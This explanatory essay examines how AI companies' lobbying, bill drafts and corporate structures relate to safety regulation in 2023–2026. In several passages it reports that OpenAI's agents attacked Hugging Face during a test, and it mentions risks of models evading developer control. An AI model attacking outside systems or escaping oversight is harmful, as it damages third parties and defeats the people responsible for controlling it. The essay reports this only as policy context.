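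Google and Meta seemed to be speeding up while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. The last came after Anthropic had decided to delay its next model. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew a similar contrast between OpenAI and Meta. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, supported the call for a slowdown in September, as Asianet Newsable reported, but supporting a slowdown costs a company nothing unless it changes what it trains or sells.

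A company that releases models frequently may still have held some back. Google might have delayed a fifth model, or kept a dangerous one for internal use, without announcing it. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their restraint while they were asking for rules that would bind their rivals, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public on a reputation for safety. Google and Meta can fund AI with advertising revenue and have less to gain from publicizing a delay, so a comparison based on announcements will tend to favor the companies that talk about safety most.

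## Why do companies that call for regulation oppose particular laws?

In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei that AI development should slow down. President Donald Trump dismissed the idea, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

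Calling for regulation can make business sense. In the race models, companies that would each cut corners if left alone can all earn more when a common rule makes everyone careful. But a company has to comply with the particular law that passes, and it gains most if that law is lenient, takes effect late or restricts other companies more.

A lab can sincerely want Congress to pass a safety bill and still have a financial reason to lobby for a weaker version. Suppose a strict rule would cost the lab $1 billion a year in audits and delays, but would save it $3 billion because its rivals could no longer skimp on safety. The lab would gain $2 billion. A weaker version that lets each lab choose its own auditor might cost it only $200 million and save it $2.5 billion, since some rivals would still skimp. The lab would then gain $2.3 billion, which is $300 million more than under the strict rule.

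*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and those rules can be strict. A $5 million audit would take 10% of the yearly revenue of a developer with $50 million in sales, but only about 0.01% of OpenAI's. A large lab might welcome such audits partly because they would hurt smaller competitors.

A company's support for a law is weak evidence that the law is good, and its opposition is weak evidence that the company is greedy. A more useful question is whether a company that opposed a law offered a workable alternative that would have bound the company itself.

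### OpenAI's move away from licensing

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. Days later he and two colleagues said they meant systems well beyond existing ones, and that smaller projects should be exempt. The proposal would have bound OpenAI once it built those systems. It might also have protected the company from newcomers, who would have needed a license to catch up.

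OpenAI was less welcoming to a law that affected what it already sold. The European Union's AI Act puts many of its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2022, in documents that TIME published in June 2023, OpenAI argued to EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Under this approach, most of the duties would have fallen on the customer who built the hiring tool. That is reasonable for hiring, because the customer knows what the tool is for and OpenAI may not, but it is less reasonable when the model itself could help somebody build a weapon. The final Act, passed in 2024, put separate duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

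Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and took nearly the opposite position on licensing. He said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a powerful model, and asked instead for a single, light federal framework. Two months earlier, OpenAI had suggested to the White House that companies that volunteered to work with the federal government should get relief from state laws. The voluntary arrangement was workable, but it would have bound OpenAI only while OpenAI chose to take part.

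Since 2023, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, and a president hostile to regulation had taken office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the same reversal across the federal government, which went from considering licenses to fighting the states' attempts to regulate. OpenAI could sincerely have become more worried about foreign competitors. But both the systems that would have needed licenses and the dangers Altman had wanted the licenses to prevent were closer in 2025 than in 2023.

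The EU later offered companies a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond what the Act required. Meta must still follow the Act, so its refusal was mainly a disagreement about how to comply.

### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California nearly enacted the first American law aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them if their models caused serious harm.

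OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that rules on frontier models and national security should come from the federal government, and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticized any of the bill's provisions, and that companies couldn't avoid the bill by moving because it applied to any company doing business in California. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, and the following year Altman argued against one of the strictest forms a federal law could take.

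Meta objected because a company that publishes a model's weights can't shut down other people's copies or control how they alter them. It still opposed the bill after Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control and shifted responsibility for an altered model to anyone who spent more than $10 million altering it.

Other critics thought the bill would be impossible to obey. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, argued that developers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the law required of them, according to Rachael Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards*, a radio report from the weeks before the governor's decision. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill well intentioned but ill informed.

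Ng had a point, because no test can establish that a general-purpose model won't cause a disaster. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had promised in Seoul that year to set thresholds for dangerous abilities, test their models for those abilities and hold back models they couldn't make safe. A company that thought it could keep those promises would have had trouble arguing that a similar legal duty was too vague to follow.

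Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. It wanted to remove a proposed state agency and the state's power to penalize a company before any harm had occurred. Under Anthropic's proposal, courts would consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it was liable for a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, accepted much of this in August. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he wasn't certain.

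Anthropic's alternative was workable, since most of it went into the bill, and it would have applied to Anthropic. But it also replaced some preventive measures with liability, which deters a company least when the damage is more than the company could pay.

Myrow reported that Musk defended the bill. His company xAI was spending enough on computing that the law would have covered it, so he was supporting a law that could have burdened his own business. But xAI was well behind OpenAI at the time, and a company that is catching up has less to lose from a rule that slows the leaders.

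Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Taken at face value, his objections supported regulating more companies than Wiener had proposed.

### Lighter laws in California and New York

Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the new bills from California, New York and Michigan and found that, after the veto, state lawmakers put more weight on transparency and less on liability. Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

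Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. The month before, OpenAI had asked Newsom to count a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so its alternative would have added little to what it had already accepted. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it.

Anthropic's endorsement was useful to Wiener, but the company gave up little by offering it. Anthropic had already been publishing a safety policy for two years, so the law mainly made its rivals do the same. Here the company's interest probably did coincide with the public's.

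Anthropic supports regulation, but Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, criticized New York's RAISE bill as too broad and said that large fines for technical mistakes could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the bill, answered that it applied only to companies that spent a great deal on training. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and replace much of the text with language like California's. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended version.

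So Anthropic had an alternative that would bind it, a law similar to SB 53. But like OpenAI, it was more comfortable with having to disclose its plans than with being banned from releasing a dangerous model.

### Federal preemption

*Federal preemption* means a national law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can set a *floor*, which replaces weaker state rules but lets states go further, or a *ceiling*, which stops states from adding anything.

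OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws in March 2025. The usual argument is that a company can't reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. Altman made this argument to the Senate, and technology groups were still making it in October 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Differing deadlines and definitions add work, especially for a small developer without a legal department. But state laws on catastrophic risk had been growing more alike. Hochul's changes made the New York law resemble California's, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker in Utah, has helped lead a national group of state legislators who coordinate their bills.

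Congress's first serious attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, proposed by Republicans in 2025, that would have put nothing in their place. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Commerce Committee rewrote the proposal because of Senate procedural rules, so that states would have to comply to receive broadband money. Amodei called the moratorium "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models and manage risks, according to Biometric Update. His alternative would have bound Anthropic, but again only to do what it was already doing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

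Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that kept them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Two months later the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Fiefia, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

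In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the Great American AI Act, which would have combined federal safety rules with a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the safety rules were the best federal framework anybody had proposed, but he also thought the draft would do more harm than good because it preempted so much state law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called on Congress to fix the bill and pass it. His position shows that somebody with no product to sell can want a law and still oppose a particular bill.

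### Money in the 2026 elections

People and companies with an interest in AI put large sums into the midterm elections, on both sides of the debate over regulation. The main group favoring light regulation was Leading the Future, whose backers included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the group wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Public First, which supports stricter rules, formed a few months later to counter it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million.

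| Group | Spent on the midterms | Candidates for Congress it backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and Public First supplied its own total. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. The success rates are weak evidence of influence, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

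The groups fought hardest over Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million, backed out of giving another $25 million. Both groups then largely avoided close races. Just 5% of their direct spending went to contested seats in the general election, according to Sledge's calculation from federal records shortly before the vote (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

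Meta also retreated, taking back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to a journalist whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, but that spending was for his politics in general, so it isn't good evidence of what xAI wants from AI law.

Brockman's gifts were personal, so OpenAI can say they don't represent its policy. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on the condition that the money not go to elections. Both distinctions are real but weak, because voters and lawmakers know who runs OpenAI, and a non-profit that receives money for its other work can spend more of its existing money on campaigns.

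Anthropic's side helped candidates who want stronger laws than Anthropic has proposed. Public First supported Wiener, who won a seat in the House, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who is now a sponsor of the strictest of the three main AI bills in Congress. This spending suggests that Anthropic doesn't only want weak rules.

Money spent on blocking a law usually achieves more than the same amount spent on passing one. A bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, so opponents only need to stop it at one of these stages. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they will need at least four Republican votes. A company that wants no law can often rely on Congress failing to agree.

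### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Each company developing frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

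1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes controls to stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

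The accord has one advantage over a promise by a single lab, which is that it covers Google, Meta and xAI as well as the two companies that had been asking for rules. It also allows for later legislation. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," the companies wrote, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

But the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalties for companies that break it. It also sets no standards for the audits and leaves open who picks the auditors. It doesn't limit the speed of AI development, although Amodei had called for slower progress only 17 days before he signed it. Trump framed AI development as a race, telling the executives that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating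 ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In the first part of the earlier example, a common rule was worth $3 billion to the lab because it stopped rivals from cutting corners. A rule without penalties can do little to stop them, so signing the accord required little of the companies and benefited them little. One part of the accord has since become more definite. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors. If the companies can choose any auditor, however, a lab could meet the deadline by hiring an undemanding one.

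### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would have required developers of frontier models, including Anthropic, to test them, publish the findings, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and pay for regular outside evaluations. People who usually want the same things as Anthropic criticized the draft heavily, mostly because it would be so hard to stop a dangerous model under it.

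Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, who would not have to defer to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

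Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and labs could choose and pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Anthropic might choose a strict evaluator anyway, but its rivals wouldn't have to, so much of the competitive pressure would have remained.

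The draft would also have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should preempt state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the best measures in Anthropic's framework. Bores pointed out that the draft was weaker than that framework and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own test it should not have preempted any state law. Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the company had put its business interests ahead of safety.

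Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. It would keep evaluators at work continuously and give them better access to information, both improvements on the bill that Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. A court could also halt a lab's internal use of a model, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. That attack caused far less damage than the draft requires before a model can be blocked, but the developer would have had to report it.

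Anthropic also had a reason to fear the government that had little to do with avoiding safety work. The Pentagon had already cut ties with it, and in June 2026 the Trump administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reported. In August, five Democratic senators complained that federal oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A company with this experience might want a judge to review any official's decision to shut down its product. Bullock and the journalist Kelsey Piper both thought this fear explained much of the draft.

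Fear of the president explains the court hearing in the draft fairly well. It doesn't explain why the judge would be instructed to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use, or why Anthropic would take power away from the states, whose courts and attorneys general are among the few other bodies able to restrain a lab. Those provisions look more like an attempt by the company to protect its freedom to sell.

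Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of work with the federal government, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He also promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and to propose standards for evaluators and ways to stop labs from shopping around for a lenient one. He noted that the draft took its thresholds from California law and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticized the draft as too broad, saying that its definition of a frontier system could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

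Amodei went much further on November 30. His essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments before training, give evaluators the same access as employees, let the government block unsafe models, and possibly impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) judged the proposal more detailed and explicit than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

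The wait would bind Anthropic, since it is at least four times as long as the 14 days the company now observes voluntarily. A rival could reply that a speed limit helps whoever is ahead when it starts, and Anthropic is at or near the front. Still, few companies have proposed a rule that would restrict their most valuable activity so directly. The proposal is still an outline, and the October draft shows how much can be lost when an outline becomes a bill.

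### The three proposals in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none was close to becoming law. The table compares them with Anthropic's two versions. The first three rows are based on Hashim and colleagues, the fourth on Hashim, and the last on Common Dreams.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate the models | How the government could block one | Limit on speed |
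|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Independent organizations | Commerce Department order | None |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | By refusing approval, which every release would need | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Department order | Regulator could cap how fast capabilities grow |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators that certify themselves and that labs pay | Court order | None |
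| Amodei's November outline | Independent evaluators inside the companies | Government authority to block | Possible wait of 60 to 90 days |

None of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws. In July the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but on November 19 Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that protect people less well, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls that bill "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Companies' positions on these bills therefore help distinguish two motives. A company that only wanted to escape 50 sets of rules would still dislike the bills, while one that wanted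 strong federal safety rules could now support them without asking the states to give anything up.

In September OpenAI backed the requirement for independent audits in the FRONTIER Act but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). A legal duty to undergo audits would bind OpenAI, a clear advance on the voluntary arrangement the company wanted in 2025. The MONITOR Act is harder for Altman to take a position on, because it would create something very like the licenses he requested in 2023 and the approvals he warned against in 2025.

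Anthropic's November outline is closest to the SAFE AI Act, since both would place evaluators inside the labs and allow limits on speed. The two differ on who employs the evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when a model does something unintended that harms a third party.

Google, Meta and xAI have committed to much less. By signing the accord, they in effect agreed only that a law might make sense one day. Hassabis and Musk supported a slowdown in September, but neither offered a text comparable to Anthropic's. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals and name no lab as a supporter of any of them. It is early to hold this against the companies, since two of the proposals are only weeks old. But Google and Meta could have proposed their own draft, as Anthropic did, and accepted the criticism.

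Some bills also deserve criticism. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying the order. But it covers systems that a company offers to others and leaves out incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the act might not have covered the event that inspired it. A lab could reasonably ask for changes, and a request for broader coverage would be good evidence that the lab meant well.

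Competition from abroad is a better argument against some laws than others. An American limit on the pace of AI development would bind American companies but not Chinese labs. Amodei gives this as one reason for opposing a full stop, and for opposing the permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed, though he did offer an alternative that would slow Anthropic down. The argument has little force against disclosure laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents takes hardly any time from research.

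The SAFE AI Act's timing would suit a company that wanted credit for supporting a strict law without having to comply with most of it soon. Emergency orders could begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the act passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not take effect until July 2028. Clark, at Anthropic, thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. The sponsors, not the companies, chose the delay, and a new regulator needs time to hire people who can evaluate these models. If a lab endorses the bill, it will be easier to judge the lab's sincerity by whether it also asks Congress for an earlier date.

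## Can a company's legal structure protect safety from its investors?

Until a law takes effect, each lab's directors decide how much revenue to give up for safety, so it matters who can replace those directors. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual legal structures, which their founders designed to keep investors from pushing them into dangerous shortcuts. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that labs would drop inconvenient safety policies, argued that these structures would fail too:

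1. Staying at the frontier takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, big investors can pay for it.
2. Those backers have to justify the expense, so they won't fund a lab that might shelve a model for altruistic reasons.
3. A lab that seems willing to do that will lose its money and chips to a less cautious rival, so every lab at the frontier ends up maximizing profit.
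4. A legal structure can't prevent this, because executives and investors can change it, or move the staff and the chips to another company.

Hermle and Leicht accepted that safer models often sell better. Their argument is about cases where safety and profit conflict.

They were right about the cost of staying at the frontier, but less so about who would pay it. According to thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In five years it had used up less than a tenth of what it raised, because customers paid for most of its spending.

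Investors have also been more tolerant than Hermle and Leicht expected. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Axios had suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock for this reason, but investors paid more than Anthropic had first asked. They may have doubted that Anthropic would use this freedom much, since it also told them that most measures to slow down would have to cover the whole industry.

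OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, and neither seems to have lost a supplier as a result. That is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, though the delays lasted only weeks.

### Computing bills that don't depend on revenue

Anthropic buys computing power years ahead and owes much of the money even if its sales fall. Reported totals differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* took its figure, which covers six partners, from a September draft of the prospectus. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* counted both signed agreements and capacity Anthropic had only reserved. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* added up the deals named in the October version, in which Anthropic left its own total blank. The Tech Portal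 reported that Anthropic added that total in November.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed agreements, plus reserved capacity | UA.News |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal named in October, plus reserved capacity | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases | The Tech Portal |

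The September total was $518 billion. In the October version, the deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google were about $53 billion larger, and Anthropic named two more suppliers, Nscale and Lambda, with contracts worth up to $86 billion. These changes bring the total to $657 billion, and adding the $125 billion to $150 billion of chip capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031 gives the October figure of $782 billion to $807 billion. The November total is probably higher because it includes deals that the company had mentioned without describing. It also runs to 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

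Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. According to Tom's Hardware, it can cancel about $431 billion owed to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft only in narrow cases, such as a supplier's breach of contract. The Nscale and Lambda contracts also give it few ways to end them. But it can end the SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) included that deal in the roughly $500 billion it called non-cancellable.

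Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so its revenue would have to grow by half just to cover them. The SpaceX deal accounts for about $37 billion of the annual cost. The other four would cost about $66 billion a year, slightly less than current revenue, but Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other suppliers.

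Anthropic can afford a slow year. It has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, but it had $131.8 billion at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion more. At least two-thirds of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. A pause in training could bring in some revenue, because Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it can supply, and it could rent them some of the idle chips.

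Some of the financing, though, gets more expensive if revenue falls short. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward its lease payments. According to UA.News, the interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom could then also convert the debt into shares at 85% of their market price, so each dollar of debt would buy about $1.18 worth of stock. Some defaults could make much of what Anthropic owes on its leases due at once, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

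Amazon has no vote at Anthropic and no seat on its board. But according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, and Amazon will release up to $15 billion of financing only as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Hermle and Leicht's argument applies better to suppliers and lenders with contracts like these than to shareholders.

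### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with donors instead of shareholders, so nobody could demand a return. But it has said it raised only about $135 million in donations, far too little for the computing power it wanted.

In 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI set up a *capped-profit* company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and chose its own members. Microsoft, which became the largest investor, had no vote on who joined the board.

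On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains, so investors had little legal ground to object. One investor, Microsoft, instead offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, many with valuable stakes in the company, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

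OpenAI's board lost its dispute with Altman even though it held all the votes. Microsoft supplied the company's computing power and had rights to its technology, so employees could have moved there and continued their work. The directors risked keeping control of a company with no staff. This is what Hermle and Leicht meant when they wrote that people and chips can move. But the dispute wasn't a clear test of safety against profit, because the directors accused Altman of not being candid with them and never told the public that a particular model was dangerous. Employees might have supported the board if it had shown them such a danger.

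TIME reported that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic while it was designing its own structure, thought it could.

Investors' money later helped end OpenAI's cap on profits. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, said a funding round of up to $40 billion could shrink to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to take control of the business away from the nonprofit. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both officials supervise charities, and either could have gone to court to stop the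 change.

OpenAI completed the conversion that October. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, and Microsoft about 27%. Under terms that the two attorneys general negotiated, the foundation kept more power than its stake would suggest:

- It appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
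- Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance. These rules are stricter than those of most public benefit corporations. Their weakness is that the foundation's directors apply them, and at the time of the conversion all but one of those directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

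### What public benefit law permits and requires

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can delay a product for safety if they can plausibly connect the delay to the company's long-term value. If the company is a public benefit corporation, they can also delay it to protect other people, even if the delay permanently costs shareholders money.

The difference between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation matters most when somebody offers to buy the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The board of a public benefit corporation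 could have taken that worry into account.

The law gives directors wide discretion but requires little of them. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit the company has chosen, but the law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Suppose releasing a model now would earn $1 billion but carry a small risk of serious harm to outsiders. Directors could probably either release or delay it without breaking the law, provided they informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years.

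Only shareholders can sue over this balancing duty. Together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is publicly listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Going public therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors, since about 24,100 shares are enough at the November offer price. OpenAI is still private, and a 2% stake in it was worth $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

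A fund could buy $2 million of Anthropic shares and go to court to make the company more careful, or to challenge caution that the fund thought was costing it money. Either suit would probably fail, since judges rarely overturn an informed decision by directors who don't have a conflict of interest.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and two of them consist of a single share each. The *Long-Term Benefit Trust* owns one of these. It has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and its share lets them elect and remove most of the directors. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

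The other single share belongs to Founder LLC, a company made up of Anthropic's seven co-founders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and that new shares can't dilute it. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. The seven own only about an eighth of the company, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

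| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing three of the seven directors | The trust |
| Filling or emptying a fourth seat | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |
| Electing the other three directors | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Selling the company, if it comes to a shareholder vote | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
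| Dissolving the trust | All seven founders, plus a majority of shareholders with voting rights |

News reports often say the trust has four of the seven board seats, but the fourth is conditional. La Nación reports that the founders are expected to control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, will sit on it.

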